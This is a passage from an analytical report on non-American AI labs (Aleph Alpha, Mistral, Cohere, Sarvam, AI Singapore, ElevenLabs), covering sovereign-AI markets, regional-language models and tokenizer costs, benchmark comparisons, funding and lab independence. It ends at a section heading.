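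Government contracts are harder to measure. In 2025, Aleph Alpha called its multi-year framework contracts with Germany's Federal Employment Agency and BWI, which runs the armed forces' IT, "substantial", but didn't give their value. A framework contract sets the terms for later orders and doesn't necessarily guarantee any. The two contracts brought in at most €41.5 million that year, since that was Aleph Alpha's revenue from all customers, according to its accounts. Anthropic takes in about that much every five or six hours.

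France's intelligence service dropped the American data-analysis company Palantir over worries about relying too much on the United States, according to Digital Journal's *French spies drop AI giant Palantir over US overreliance fears* (2026).

Interest in non-American suppliers rose sharply after the June order. Four days later, Cohere described its incoming enquiries as "huge" (Riehl, *Cohere sees “huge” inbound after the US blocks Anthropic’s latest models*, 2026). A German news report, *Anthropic-Sperre treibt Nachfrage nach KI außerhalb der USA* (2026), described a similar jump in demand. OpenAI gave customers abroad another reason to worry by excluding them from its limited release of GPT-5.6 (Digital Journal, *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only*, 2026).

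Cohere took advantage of the moment, with Aidan Gomez warning within a week of the order that Europe risked "total irrelevance" without technology of its own, according to Digital Journal's *Europe risks 'total irrelevance' without sovereign tech* (2026). But enquiries don't always become contracts, and a large bank or ministry can easily take six months to approve a supplier. Cohere's figures to the end of September show no obvious surge. If the June order produced many contracts, they should show up in Cohere's revenue during the first half of 2027.

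### How Aleph Alpha gave up the race

Aleph Alpha tried to build this business in a single country. It started in 2019 and released its Luminous model, which worked in five languages, in April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT. When ChatGPT appeared, German politicians and newspapers wanted a domestic rival, and Aleph Alpha was the obvious candidate. In November 2023, with about 60 employees, it announced that it had raised more than $500 million.

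Most of this wasn't ordinary investment. Bergen found that €300 million was a ten-year research grant from the Dieter Schwarz Foundation, set up by the German billionaire behind Schwarz Group, which owns Lidl. Only €110 million bought shares. The rest, roughly €50 million, was future revenue that investors guaranteed. At €30 million a year, the grant would pay for a respectable research institute but wouldn't be enough to compete near the frontier.

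In August 2024, Aleph Alpha stopped trying to outperform the models of OpenAI and Meta. Its new main product, PhariaAI, was software that helps companies and governments use AI models from any developer. The company continued to train models, but small ones. The two it launched with PhariaAI had 7 billion parameters each, about a hundredth as many as DeepSeek's R1, which came out a few months later.

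Jonas Andrulis, the company's founder and its chief executive at the time, told Bergen that "just having an European LLM is not sufficient as a business model". The decision made sense given the company's revenue. It had about €20 million of recurring revenue from 30 to 40 customers, or around €600,000 per customer, and 90% to 95% of its business was in Germany. Even if it had spent all of that revenue on research, it would have spent less than a tenth of what Z.ai spent on research compute over roughly the same period.

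The new strategy brought in more money. Aleph Alpha's revenue reached €31 million in 2024, well above the €20 million it had promised investors. But in 2025 revenue reached only €41.5 million, compared with a forecast of €70 million. Some of this revenue may have come from the investors who had guaranteed it, in which case sales on the open market were even lower.

Few German organizations seem to have been willing to pay extra for a German model when better ones were available. German demand for technology in general didn't limit Aleph Alpha's sales. Bergen cites a forecast that German-speaking countries would spend $330 billion on computing and software in 2026, and Aleph Alpha's 2025 revenue was less than 0.02% of that.

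Management also deserves some of the blame. People close to the company described slow decisions, and German media reported missed sales targets and product delays. Andrulis concentrated on German customers although some colleagues wanted to expand abroad, and Luminous went without notable updates while Mistral kept releasing new models. A better-run company might have earned several times as much in Germany, but it would still have been far too small to pay for frontier research. Mukherjee and Ersen (2026) reported that Cohere decided to buy Aleph Alpha to reach European governments and regulated companies, which suggests that the customer relationships were worth more than the models.

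### American versions of sovereignty

American companies noticed this market early, and *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) examines how they sell to it. Amazon plans to invest €7.8 billion in a European Sovereign Cloud, more than twice what Mistral raised in its record round, and promises to keep customers' data in the EU. Microsoft and Google have similar offers, and the three companies together hold about two thirds of the world's cloud market. Nvidia sells "sovereign AI" infrastructure to more than ten countries, and OpenAI is helping to build data centers in Norway and the United Arab Emirates through its OpenAI for Countries program.

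These products keep data in the region, and encryption can limit what the supplier's staff see. But the CLOUD Act, a 2018 American law, lets US authorities demand data from American companies even if the servers are abroad. The supplier can also cut off a customer on its own initiative, as Microsoft did with an Israeli military unit in 2025. That year, France's digital minister called American companies' partnerships in Europe "sovereignty-washing".

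| Option | Where the data go | Can the customer keep the model? | Can the US government stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| American model through an API | The supplier's servers | No | Yes |
| American sovereign cloud | The supplier's servers in the region | Only if the weights are open | Yes |
| Mistral or Cohere model on the customer's servers | Nowhere | Yes, if the contract allows it | It can stop new chips, but not the running model |
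| Free open-weight model on the customer's servers | Nowhere | Yes | It can stop new chips, but not the running model |

An American cloud is good enough for a company that mainly needs to satisfy a privacy regulator, and it offers far more services than Mistral can. European labs have an advantage only with customers for whom an American cloud isn't good enough, such as a ministry that fears the US government. These customers are rarer but probably less sensitive to price.

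Microsoft seems to think both kinds of customer are worth pursuing. In July, it agreed to spend billions of dollars on Mistral's computing capacity in Europe (Hsiao, 2026, *Microsoft's multibillion-dollar Mistral deal gives regulated industries European alternative to US-controlled AI*). Hsiao explains the deal as a response to companies and ministries that want advanced AI without putting their data on American-operated infrastructure. The deal brings Mistral business, but it also gives an American company a large role in a product that customers buy to depend less on American companies.

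The last two rows of the table are nearly identical, which is a more serious problem for Mistral and Cohere. A client that downloads Kimi, GLM or OpenAI's gpt-oss gets the same technical control without paying a licence fee, and it can hire a consultancy to do the engineering. In the bank example, a consultancy that charged $1.2 million a year for the same work would save the bank $800,000 and still make a 38% margin over four years.

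The lab knows its own model better than a consultancy does and can take responsibility for fixing it. Some customers won't accept Chinese weights, and American open models trail the best Chinese ones. The best customers for a European or Canadian lab are therefore organizations that distrust both the United States and China and lack the staff to run a free model themselves. Government agencies fit this description better than most companies.

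No supplier can offer independence from American chips. Singh and Sengupta note that American companies design most advanced AI chips and that factories in Taiwan and South Korea make them. A customer could keep using its existing chips after an export ban, but it couldn't easily replace or add to them.

Singh and Sengupta treat control as a matter of degree. In their model, spending x on data, computing or norms produces control equal to

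1 − e^(−a × x)

where a measures how effectively the buyer spends its money. If the first $5 million gets a buyer halfway to full control, the next $5 million adds only another quarter. The authors chose this curve partly for convenience and apply it to countries, but it also fits what companies buy. Moving a model onto their own servers removes several risks at once for a few million dollars. Designing their own chips would cost billions and remove only one more.

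### The critique of sovereignty as a product

Besides criticizing the gaps in the American offers, Yew and colleagues argue that companies have turned sovereignty, a disputed political idea, into a product and can therefore define it to suit what they sell. For a state, sovereignty can mean control over what crosses its borders, effective authority at home, the exclusion of outside powers, or recognition by other states. A data center in Frankfurt helps a state control what crosses its borders but doesn't exclude an outside power that can order the operator to shut it down.

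The main comparison is with the oil industry. Aramco, which was American-owned for much of the 20th century, presented its business in Saudi Arabia as a partnership that would modernize the country. In Iran, a British company answered disputes over its concession with complicated royalty formulas, which turned arguments about who should control the oil into arguments about how to divide the money. When Middle Eastern countries later nationalized their oil, they still depended on foreign experts, partly because local workers had mostly learned to operate particular suppliers' machines.

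Yew and colleagues see a similar risk in Nvidia's software for building sovereign models. The tools are free to download, but running them in production requires a licence that starts at $4,500 per chip per year. For a bank with 64 chips, that is $288,000 a year. Staff who have learned only Nvidia's tools would also find it harder to switch to another company's chips.

The comparison with oil has limits, some of which the authors acknowledge. Oil companies came to extract a resource the host country owned, while AI companies come to sell a product. A customer that holds a model's weights can also technically copy and run them without the supplier's permission, so it is in a stronger position than a country that had oil but couldn't run its own refineries.

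The critique applies to Mistral and Cohere too. A ministry that needs Mistral's engineers for every update has changed suppliers without becoming independent. Yew and colleagues recommend measuring how much technology a supplier transfers. After its nationalization, Aramco began to score its suppliers on local training, research and wages. For an AI contract, a useful test would be whether the client's staff can retrain the model, or replace it with a competitor's, without the supplier's help. Labs have a commercial reason to withhold that ability, since it would let the client leave.

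### Should governments buy from domestic labs?

A government can help a young lab more by buying its products than by giving it money. Regular orders give the lab revenue it can show to lenders, and officials who use the product every day find its faults. A ministry's approval also reassures cautious banks. Private customers may all be unwilling to go first, especially when the software will handle secrets, so a government preference for domestic suppliers can start a market that wouldn't otherwise exist.

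Canada has chosen to buy shares in Cohere, which *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) calls a commercial investment. At a 70% gross margin, the government would have to buy $1.6 billion of Cohere's services to leave the company with as much money as the full $1.14 billion investment. Purchases would give the public services to use, while buying shares gets money to Cohere sooner and the shares could gain value.

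Ownership also gives the government a reason to choose Cohere when it buys AI, even if another product is better. The investment will arrive in stages, and Cohere has to report on its progress. It has promised to keep its headquarters and build computing infrastructure in Canada, and to provide research partnerships and at least 1,000 technical jobs by 2030. None of these promises concerns the quality of its models, so Cohere could meet all of them and still fall two years behind the frontier.

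Aleph Alpha had political support, domestic investors and guaranteed revenue, but its main model still went without important updates. It's impossible to know whether tougher customers would have helped, but protection evidently didn't make the company competitive. Civil servants would be left using a weak product, because they can't switch tools as easily as a private company can. EU law also generally prevents governments from favoring domestic companies over those from other member states, with exceptions for security, so a German preference for German AI would often have to become a European one.

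Baden-Württemberg's system uses Aleph Alpha's model for some tasks and Mistral's for others, which is a sensible compromise, though perhaps an unintended one. A government could extend this by buying the interface and support from a domestic lab, testing the available models every six months, and using the best one it trusts. The lab would get its first customer but would have to keep competing to supply the model. This would protect users well but make the lab's revenue less certain, and so harder to borrow against.

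### How large a lab control can pay for

The research budget that this business can support is roughly

revenue × (gross margin − share of revenue spent on sales and administration)

Cohere has about $400 million in recurring revenue and a gross margin of about 70%. If we assume that sales and administration take 30% of revenue, which is fairly generous for a company growing this fast, $160 million a year is left for research. Investors can add to that for some years, but revenue from customers eventually has to replace their money.

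| Research on the scale of | Yearly cost | Revenue needed | Customers at $1.3m each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere's own revenue | $160m | $400m | 300 |
| Z.ai, first half of 2026 | $634m | $1.6bn | About 1,200 |
| Anthropic's compute, third quarter of 2026 | About $24bn | $60bn | About 46,000 |

The Anthropic row is based on the assumption that research still takes 60% of the company's compute, and it excludes salaries. No plausible number of banks and ministries would pay for research on that scale, but research on Z.ai's scale looks possible. If Cohere kept growing at 19% a quarter, it would have $1.6 billion of recurring revenue in about two years, though Z.ai will probably be spending more by then.

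Cohere could hardly reach that scale in one country. Ten markets that each matched Aleph Alpha's 2025 revenue would bring in €415 million, only slightly more than Cohere's present revenue. A lab of Z.ai's size would have to sell control across Europe, Canada, much of Asia and probably the United States. It would be a foreign supplier in most of those places, and some governments would want a domestic lab for the same reasons that Canada wants Cohere.

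## Specializing in regional languages or single tasks

A lab that sells control often has to persuade customers to accept a weaker model. A specialist lab hopes to offer a better model for one language or one kind of work. That is easier to sell, but the lab has to keep its lead as general models improve.

### Why general models do worse in many languages

Models learn a language from text, and most languages have far less text online than English does. As a result, a model's performance can vary widely between languages. On SEA-HELM, a set of tests for Southeast Asian languages, Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3 Super scored 71 in Indonesian, 22 in Tamil and 5 in Burmese, according to *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026), a technical report from the research programme AI Singapore.

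Tokenizers can put regional languages at a second disadvantage. A tokenizer splits text into tokens, and developers usually build its vocabulary before they train the model. They start with single bytes and repeatedly join the most frequent neighboring pair in a large sample of text. After about 100,000 joins, common English words are single tokens. A script that rarely appears in the sample gets few joins, so its words stay in small pieces. Companies charge by the token, so the same message costs more in such a script. It also takes longer to process and uses more of the limited amount of text a model can handle at once.

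*The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam, 2026) measured this with 2,009 sentences professionally translated into Indian languages. The table shows the number of tokens in each language divided by the number for the same sentences in English.

| Language | GPT-4 | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4o | Sarvam 105B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 4.78 | 2.81 | 1.57 | 1.31 |
| Marathi | 5.04 | 3.00 | 1.82 | 1.39 |
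| Tamil | 7.63 | 3.07 | 1.98 | 1.47 |
| Odia | 12.48 | 5.58 | 5.01 | 1.43 |
| Santali | 12.76 | 6.44 | 13.72 | 1.81 |

Suppose a company's support bot handles 100,000 chats a month. In English, each chat has 800 tokens of input and 400 of output, which makes 80 million and 40 million tokens a month. GPT-4o costs $2.50 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, so the monthly bill is

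80 × $2.50 + 40 × $10 = $600

In Marathi, the main language of Mumbai's state, the same chats take 1.82 times as many tokens and cost about $1,090. Arimbur and colleagues did this sum in rupees for several models, using list prices from November. Converted to dollars, the monthly bills are:

| Model | English | Marathi | Odia |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | $600 | $1,090 | $3,000 |
| GPT-5 mini | $100 | $181 | $501 |
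| DeepSeek's Flash model, at peak hours | $72 | $216 | $401 |
| Sarvam 105B | $38 | $53 | $54 |

DeepSeek's model is cheaper than GPT-5 mini in English but more expensive in Marathi, although DeepSeek charges half as much outside peak hours. A lab that competes with cheap Chinese models therefore has a slightly better chance in Marathi than in English. The table leaves out quality, so it doesn't show which model is the best value. The three researchers promote their own tokenizer, which gives them a reason to stress the problem, but they published the raw counts.

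An efficient tokenizer gives a specialist only a short-lived advantage in a large language. Sarvam 105B, from the Indian lab Sarvam AI, needs 72% fewer tokens than GPT-4 for the same Marathi text but only about 23% fewer than GPT-4o, and OpenAI kept GPT-4o's tokenizer for GPT-5. Many Indians also type Hindi in Latin letters, mixed with English, and Sarvam's tokenizer saves only about 5% on social media posts written this way. The advantage can last longer in smaller languages. Sarvam still needs 71% fewer tokens than GPT-4o in Odia, and GPT-4o's tokenizer is slightly less efficient than GPT-4's in Santali, which millions of people speak in eastern India.

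Tokenizers can also handle a language poorly when it uses a common script. *Measuring the Tokenization Premium* (2026) found that GPT-4o's tokenizer did worst in Yoruba, a West African language written in Latin letters. It also found that Bengali text takes about 4.5 times as many tokens as English with the open-weight Qwen2.5, compared with 1.56 times with GPT-4o. These extra tokens can cancel some of the money people save by running a free model.

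The quality of a model's answers is harder to measure. Many tests in smaller languages are translations of English ones. Translated sentences tend to keep English patterns, and a question about American law translated into Tamil doesn't test whether a model knows Indian law. *SEA-HELM* (2025) was an attempt to avoid these problems. Native speakers help plan the tests and write or adapt the questions, and one part requires models to produce sentences that follow particular grammatical rules.

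### Two ways to build a regional model

A lab can train a regional model from scratch or continue training someone else's open-weight model on regional text. Sarvam AI's *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B* describes two models trained from scratch, entirely in India, on computers that the government's IndiaAI Mission provided. AI Singapore instead started from Nvidia's Nemotron 3 models to build SEA-LION v4.8. The smaller model in each family has about 30 billion parameters, so the two are easy to compare.

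| | Sarvam 30B | SEA-LION v4.8 30B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Random weights | Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano |
| Active parameters | 2.4bn | 3bn |
| Training tokens | 16tn | 150bn |
| Operations (6 × N × D) | 2.3 × 10^23 | 2.7 × 10^21 |
| Chip-hours | About 310,000 | 3,655 |
| Cost at $2 per chip-hour | About $620,000 | About $7,300 |

Sarvam's chip-hours are estimated by assuming its chips did as much useful work per hour as AI Singapore's. Both columns leave out post-training, which took roughly 860 additional chip-hours at AI Singapore.

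Training from scratch took about 85 times as much compute, but the run cost less than a million dollars. Most of the money probably went to experiments, data and staff. If the final run used an eighth of Sarvam's research compute, as at Z.ai, all the research compute for this model would have cost about $5 million. A lab in a middle-income country can afford that, though Sarvam 105B must have cost much more.

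In return, Sarvam chose its own tokenizer. AI Singapore kept Nvidia's, which splits Khmer, Lao and Tamil into about five times as many tokens as an earlier SEA-LION tokenizer did. Replacing a tokenizer partway through training is awkward because the model has learned separate weights for each token and would have none for the new ones. *The Tokenizer Tax Across 25 European Languages* (2026) cites earlier work in which changing the vocabulary cut token counts by 15% to 30% for neglected languages. That would help, but it wouldn't come close to undoing a fivefold increase.

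Further training worked well all the same. These are SEA-HELM scores for the larger SEA-LION model, which has 120 billion parameters, and the Nvidia model it started from:

| Language | Nemotron 3 Super | SEA-LION v4.8 120B |
|---|---|---|
| Indonesian | 70.8 | 73.1 |
| Thai | 56.6 | 68.7 |
| Vietnamese | 55.3 | 70.4 |
| Tamil | 21.8 | 56.4 |
| Burmese | 5.0 | 31.4 |
| Average of seven languages | 49.3 | 63.4 |

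The gains were largest where the original model was weakest. The 30-billion-parameter model improved much less, from 46.9 to 51.6 on average, although AI Singapore gave it more than four times as much regional training. A stronger starting model seems to gain more from the same training, which favors labs that build on the best open weights they can find. Part of the improvement came from distilling a much larger Nvidia model. AI Singapore's training of the 30-billion-parameter model took about 8,700 chip-hours in total, or about $17,000 at the same rental rate.

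### Depending on somebody else's base

Such a lab relies on a foreign company to release the next base model. SEA-LION v4.8 depends on Nvidia for its starting weights, tokenizer and teacher model. According to *Against Comparative Advantage*, the Saudi company HUMAIN built its Arabic models on Meta's Llama 2, and Alibaba has kept the latest two Qwen models closed. Even Sarvam hasn't always started from scratch. Google DeepMind's *Sarvam AI built a translation model with Gemma 3* explains that Sarvam chose a 4-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma to build a model that translates between 22 Indian languages, partly because Gemma already splits Indian text into fairly few tokens.

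This dependence is limited as long as several companies publish good weights. Computer Weekly reported that an earlier SEA-LION model combined AI Singapore's data with Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, and the newest one uses an American base. The lab kept its data and tests when it changed suppliers, and adapting a new base costs little. Chatham House treats this as hedging, because a country can adapt several open-weight models to its language without tying itself to one provider. But if every leading developer stopped publishing weights, regional labs would have to train from scratch or keep improving an old model.

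### Do regional models beat general ones?

In Sarvam's own test of 22 Indian languages, Sarvam 105B won an average of 90% of its comparisons with other models, and Sarvam 30B won 89%. The company translated 110 English prompts into each language, in both native and Latin script, and had Google's Gemini 3 compare the models' answers on fluency, correct use of the language, usefulness and length.

Outside researchers have found much weaker results. For *L3Cube-IndicQuest v2*, Jain, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 3,471 questions about India from school textbooks, exam guides and reference books. The answers are one to five words long, and the models had to give them from memory. Three people reviewed the questions and removed 20% to 25% of those that had passed the automatic checks. GPT-5.4 Mini then translated the rest into 19 Indian languages. The table gives the percentage of correct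 answers for Sarvam 30B and Google's open-weight Gemma 4 31B.

| Model | English | Hindi | Marathi | Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 62.2% | 66.9% | 60.7% | 56.9% |
| Sarvam 30B | 48.7% | 38.6% | 35.0% | 33.2% |

Gemma did better in every language tested. Sarvam's model even scored higher on questions about India in English than in Hindi. Another Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 86.9% in English, but that score is hard to interpret because the model had helped write the questions. A smaller Gemma model graded the answers, which might have biased the scores in Gemma's favor. But checking whether the right words appeared in the English answers gave almost the same ranking, so grading bias probably doesn't explain the result.

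The two tests don't necessarily contradict each other. A model can write excellent Hindi without knowing when a law took effect. Sarvam 30B also activates few parameters because Sarvam designed it for quick conversation. But a customer who reads that a model wins 90% of comparisons in Indian languages might well expect it to know more about India than a Google model of the same size.

Work that needs reasoning widens the gap. *IndicDBBench* (2026) gave models questions in ordinary language and had them write code to get the answers from a database. These are the percentages of 500 tasks they got right:

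| Model | English | Average of five Indian languages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.2% | 48.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 50.8% | 44.3% |
| Sarvam 105B | 20.0% | 13.0% |

All three models score six or seven points lower when the questions are in an Indian language. Sarvam's regional training didn't remove that loss, and its model was so far behind in English that removing the loss would have made little difference. Both OpenAI models here are smaller, cheaper versions, so the frontier is probably further ahead.

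Regional specialists do better in speech recognition. *SraVaani 1.0* (2026) compares three Indian systems, including one its authors built, with Gemini 3 Flash. The table gives each system's word error rate, roughly the percentage of words it gets wrong.

| System | Hindi | Bengali | Kannada | Assamese | Konkani |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14.5 | 24.7 | 32.9 | 23.2 | 80.9 |
| Sarvam's Saaras v3 | 14.5 | 25.0 | 31.2 | 19.1 | 57.3 |
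| IndicConformer | 13.8 | 22.7 | 28.4 | 18.5 | 53.5 |
| SraVaani 1.0 | 14.0 | 19.8 | 27.4 | 19.4 | 54.7 |

The general model has caught up with the specialized models in Hindi, but they are far ahead of it in Konkani, a smaller language of India's west coast. Even the specialized models get more than half the words wrong in Konkani, though, and the test used only 11 minutes of audio.

Developers keep changing their tests, so it is difficult to track whether a model keeps its lead as new frontier models are released. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) found no test that the main Indian developers have all adopted. Sarvam published comparisons of its 105B model with larger models of an earlier generation, such as Claude Sonnet 4. It was ahead on graduate-level science (79% against 75%) but well behind on programming (45% against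 67%). Newer general models have since beaten it easily at database work in Indian languages.

AI Singapore compared SEA-LION v4.8 only with Nvidia's models, so the results show how much adaptation helps but not whether SEA-LION beats frontier models. SEA-LION kept its advantage over one newer Nvidia model, Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, which averaged 46.1 on SEA-HELM, slightly below the older model that AI Singapore had adapted. The newer model also scored lower in Tamil, at 17.2 compared with the older model's 22.5. At least among small open models, general progress doesn't automatically bring improvement in every language.

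### A business or a public service

Investors have been much more enthusiastic about Indian-language AI than customers have. Das (2026), in *Sarvam Secures 87% of Indic AI Funding in 2026, Tracxn Reports*, found that Sarvam raised $345 million of the $399 million that went to all startups in the field in the first ten months of 2026. Dhruvaraj (2026), in *Sarvam has India's AI edge, but can it survive Big Tech's shadow?*, put its valuation at $1.51 billion and its revenue for the year to March at 451 million rupees, or about $5 million. Revenue was thirty times the previous year's, but investors still valued the company at about 300 times revenue.

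Indians are willing to pay for AI, but they mostly buy it from American companies. They spent 1.13 billion rupees on ChatGPT between April and June 2026 and 622 million on Claude, so each app took in more in one quarter than Sarvam did in a year. ChatGPT had 330 million monthly users in India in May. It is evidently good enough for most of them in a language they use.

Sarvam's low prices are part of the problem. The company handles more than two million conversations a day. If each were as long as the chats in the support-bot example, and customers paid list price for Sarvam 105B's tokens, a year of these conversations would bring in less than $400,000. Sarvam can charge more for speech and complete services, and it will have to, because even a very popular text model would earn little at these rates.

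The public case for specializing in regional languages holds even where no company can make money. Someone who speaks only Santali gains a lot from being able to ask about a pension or a medicine. Judging by OpenAI's tokenizers, the market may take a long time to serve Santali speakers. People also need models that can handle local context. Carnegie Endowment's *Speaking in Code* (2025) describes several Southeast Asian models, released from late 2023 onward, that were meant to put local languages and contexts first. SEA-HELM tests whether a model recognizes local customs and culturally offensive requests. Nvidia's larger model scored zero on the cultural questions in Burmese, and SEA-LION raised that to 38.

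This argument is stronger for adapting an open model than for training one from scratch. Even a modest benefit to Burmese speakers would justify $17,000 of chip time, though the staff and data cost far more. A government could also spend the money on recordings, texts and tests and give them to everyone, including American labs. If public Indian data made the next Gemini good at Odia, Odia speakers would benefit as much as if Sarvam had built an equally good model, though India would be no less dependent on Google.

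### Labs that do one job

ElevenLabs, which two Polish founders started in London in 2022, makes realistic synthetic voices. *ElevenLabs is in early talks to raise at a $33B valuation* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in November that the company's annual recurring revenue had reached $700 million. That may be more than either Cohere or Mistral earns, although ElevenLabs began with one narrow task. The table also includes Synthesia, a London company that makes AI video.

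| Company | Specialty | Valuation (2026) | Yearly revenue | Valuation ÷ revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs | Speech | $22bn (September) | $600m | 37 |
| Synthesia | Video | $4bn (January) | About $140m | 29 |
| Mistral | General models | €21bn (September) | Over $400m (February) | At most 61 |
| Sarvam | Indian languages | $1.51bn | About $5m | About 300 |

ElevenLabs' September valuation came from a $300 million sale of employees' shares, so the money went to staff, not research. Its growth is also a little uncertain. Recurring revenue was $600 million in September and $700 million two months later, but Dina (2026), in *ElevenLabs' CEO on $600m revenue and the AI labs*, had already put it at $600 million in July.

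General models didn't stop this growth. ChatGPT has been able to talk since 2023, and Gemini can transcribe Hindi as well as Sarvam's speech model. Over the same years, ElevenLabs' valuation rose from $9 million to $22 billion. ElevenLabs (2026) says its newest voices lead independent rankings, which would mean it still has the better product. Producing a natural voice also takes less general reasoning than programming does, so the leading labs' larger training runs may help them less in speech.

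ElevenLabs has also expanded beyond voices. Its fastest-growing product is a system of agents that answer phones, process refunds and book appointments. Businesses now provide 55% of its revenue, and its engineers work with customers to fit the agents to each company's systems. The company seems to have used its lead in voice generation to enter a larger market before that lead could disappear.

ElevenLabs' agents handle more than 15 million conversations a week and Sarvam handles about 14 million, but ElevenLabs' revenue is more than a hundred times Sarvam's. The two companies may count conversations differently, and ElevenLabs also sells voices for games and audiobooks. Still, a gap that large suggests that a specialist's income depends heavily on how much its customers can pay. An American bank saves far more by automating a phone call than an Indian insurer does, because American wages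 are much higher.

Translation looks more exposed to competition. A company such as Germany's DeepL competes with general models that translate as one step in a larger job, and with anyone who can adapt a small open model, as Sarvam did with Gemma. ElevenLabs is also an exceptional success. Investors and journalists pay little attention to the specialists that general models have already replaced, so a new company can't judge its own chances from ElevenLabs's record.

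### When a general model overtakes a specialist

If general models improve faster at the specialist's own task, the lead lasts for

the specialist's lead ÷ (general models' yearly gain − the specialist's yearly gain)

SraVaani's word error rate in Bengali is 4.9 points lower than Gemini's. If general models cut their error rate by six points a year and specialized models cut theirs by two, Gemini would catch up in about 15 months. In Hindi, where the lead is half a point, it would take about six weeks. These rates are assumptions, but they illustrate why a benchmark lead is a poor basis for a five-year business plan.

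General models improve fastest on tasks that need broad reasoning, such as database work, and in markets large enough to interest the leading labs. A company that specializes in Konkani has longer before general models catch up than one that specializes in Hindi, but it also has fewer customers. Once the specialized and general models are both good enough, most buyers ignore the remaining difference in quality and choose by price or convenience.

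Low cost helps, but rivals can easily copy it. In Marathi, Sarvam 105B costs less than a third as much as GPT-5 mini. The price of a given capability falls so quickly that OpenAI could match this within months if it wanted the business. An advantage in speed may last somewhat longer, since a caller notices a pause of even a second. Sarvam reports that its 30B model produces three to six times as much text per chip as a comparable Qwen model, and up to ten times as much in Indian languages, where its tokenizer helps. The leading labs can build small, fast models too, but they have many other uses for their engineers.

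Private data offers better protection. Sarvam's systems transcribe more than 500,000 hours of audio a month, much of it presumably recorded over the phone lines and in the accents its customers deal with. Rivals can't download these recordings, although Sarvam needs its customers' permission to train on them. But OpenAI also has private data, and with 330 million users in India, it probably receives far more written Hindi than Sarvam. A specialist should therefore look for data that doesn't pass through a chatbot, such as factory records or medical recordings.

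Regulation can slow a general competitor. ElevenLabs sells a transcription model for health care and separate agents for financial firms, which have their own compliance rules. A hospital that has spent a year approving one system won't replace it for a small gain in accuracy. The approval process also slows new specialists, and a large American company can afford more lawyers.

The evidence from ElevenLabs and Sarvam suggests that integration with a customer's systems is the strongest protection against competitors. Sarvam's technology runs voice services in ten languages for Aadhaar, India's national identity system. SBI Life, an insurer, is introducing Sarvam's agents for 80 million customers and 350,000 distributors. Replacing these systems would mean reconnecting databases, retesting ten languages and retraining staff. But this ties the customer to the whole system rather than to the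 model inside it, and the supplier could run the same system on another developer's model.

A specialist can also sell to users of general models. *Against Comparative Advantage* suggests that specialized systems could become tools that American models use, in which case a better general model would bring the specialist more work. An agent that plans a sales campaign in India might use Sarvam's voices to make the calls.

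Sarvam is keeping both possibilities open. It now hosts other developers' open-weight models on Indian servers, which would earn money even if its own models fell behind. It is also building a model with more than a trillion parameters, although it has access to only about 2,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips. By the rough conversion used earlier, those equal 5,000 H100s, or less than half a percent of what Anthropic had at the end of 2025.

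## Whether a lab can stay independent

Sarvam develops its own models, but the Indian government provided the computers used to train the two largest. The company is fairly independent of Google and OpenAI, but much less so of the government. Any lab short of money will have to rely on somebody, so it makes sense to split independence into parts that an outsider can check.

### Five things a lab can lose

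| Part | The lab has lost it when |
|---|---|
| Ownership | One outside shareholder, or a few acting together, can replace the chief executive or force a sale |
| Compute | One supplier could stop the lab's training or service, and replacing that supplier would take more than six months |
| Models | The lab couldn't release a competitive next model if one other developer stopped publishing weights or blocked its accounts |
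| Customers | The lab would have to cut its research if one customer left |
| Government | A government other than its own can stop it from releasing or supplying a model |

The thresholds are judgment calls. Six months is roughly how long a lab can go without progress before its models look outdated. Almost every lab outside China would fail the compute test if it were applied to chips, because the US government controls their export, so the test is more informative when applied to who runs the data centers.

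A lab's own government can always give it orders. Anthropic would have passed all five tests in June, but it still had to withdraw Fable 5. For its customers in Paris or Seoul, that was a foreign government's decision, so customers also need to ask which country a lab belongs to.

### Who owns Mistral

The Dutch machine maker ASML led Mistral's Series C round in September 2025 and supplied €1.3 billion of the €1.7 billion. Other investors included Nvidia, the French state investment bank Bpifrance, and the American venture firms Andreessen Horowitz, General Catalyst and Lightspeed. Samsung led the Series D round a year later. Stanciuc names as co-leads the investment firm PSG Equity and the EU's Scaleup Europe Fund, which has roughly €5 billion and is run by the Swedish firm EQT. Luxembourg also invested in the round.

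ASML paid €1.3 billion for about 11% of Mistral, which was then valued at €11.7 billion. The Series D shares diluted that stake to about 9.5%, unless ASML bought more. The shares sold in that round and the Series D together make up about 27% of Mistral today, so none of the new investors seems likely to control it.

It is harder to establish who controls Mistral's votes than who owns its shares. Mistral is a *société par actions simplifiée*, a French company type that can write almost any voting rules into its statutes, so a tenth of the shares may carry more or less than a tenth of the votes. Large investors also often get a veto over a sale or a new share issue. The shareholding arithmetic doesn't establish that the founders have a majority either, because American funds led all three of Mistral's earlier rounds, when shares were much cheaper.

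Those funds could end Mistral's independence even if they never outvote the other shareholders. A venture fund normally has to return its investors' money within about ten years, so Mistral will have to list its shares or find a buyer by the mid-2030s at the latest. Mensch said in January 2025 that the company was not for sale and planned to list. The French government can also block a non-European buyer from taking control of a company that works on sensitive technology, including AI.

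Stanciuc thinks it matters that industrial manufacturers led both rounds, since Mistral tells customers to run AI on infrastructure they control. Manufacturers need a quick sale less than venture funds do. But they have their own interests. Samsung, for example, would like Mistral to spend its money on hardware.

Microsoft may soon matter more to Mistral than any shareholder because of its deal for computing capacity. If the deal is worth $2 billion over five years, Microsoft will pay $400 million a year, about as much as Mistral's annualized revenue in February. Mistral could easily pass the ownership test and still find it hard to refuse Microsoft's requests.

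### How Cohere is absorbing Aleph Alpha

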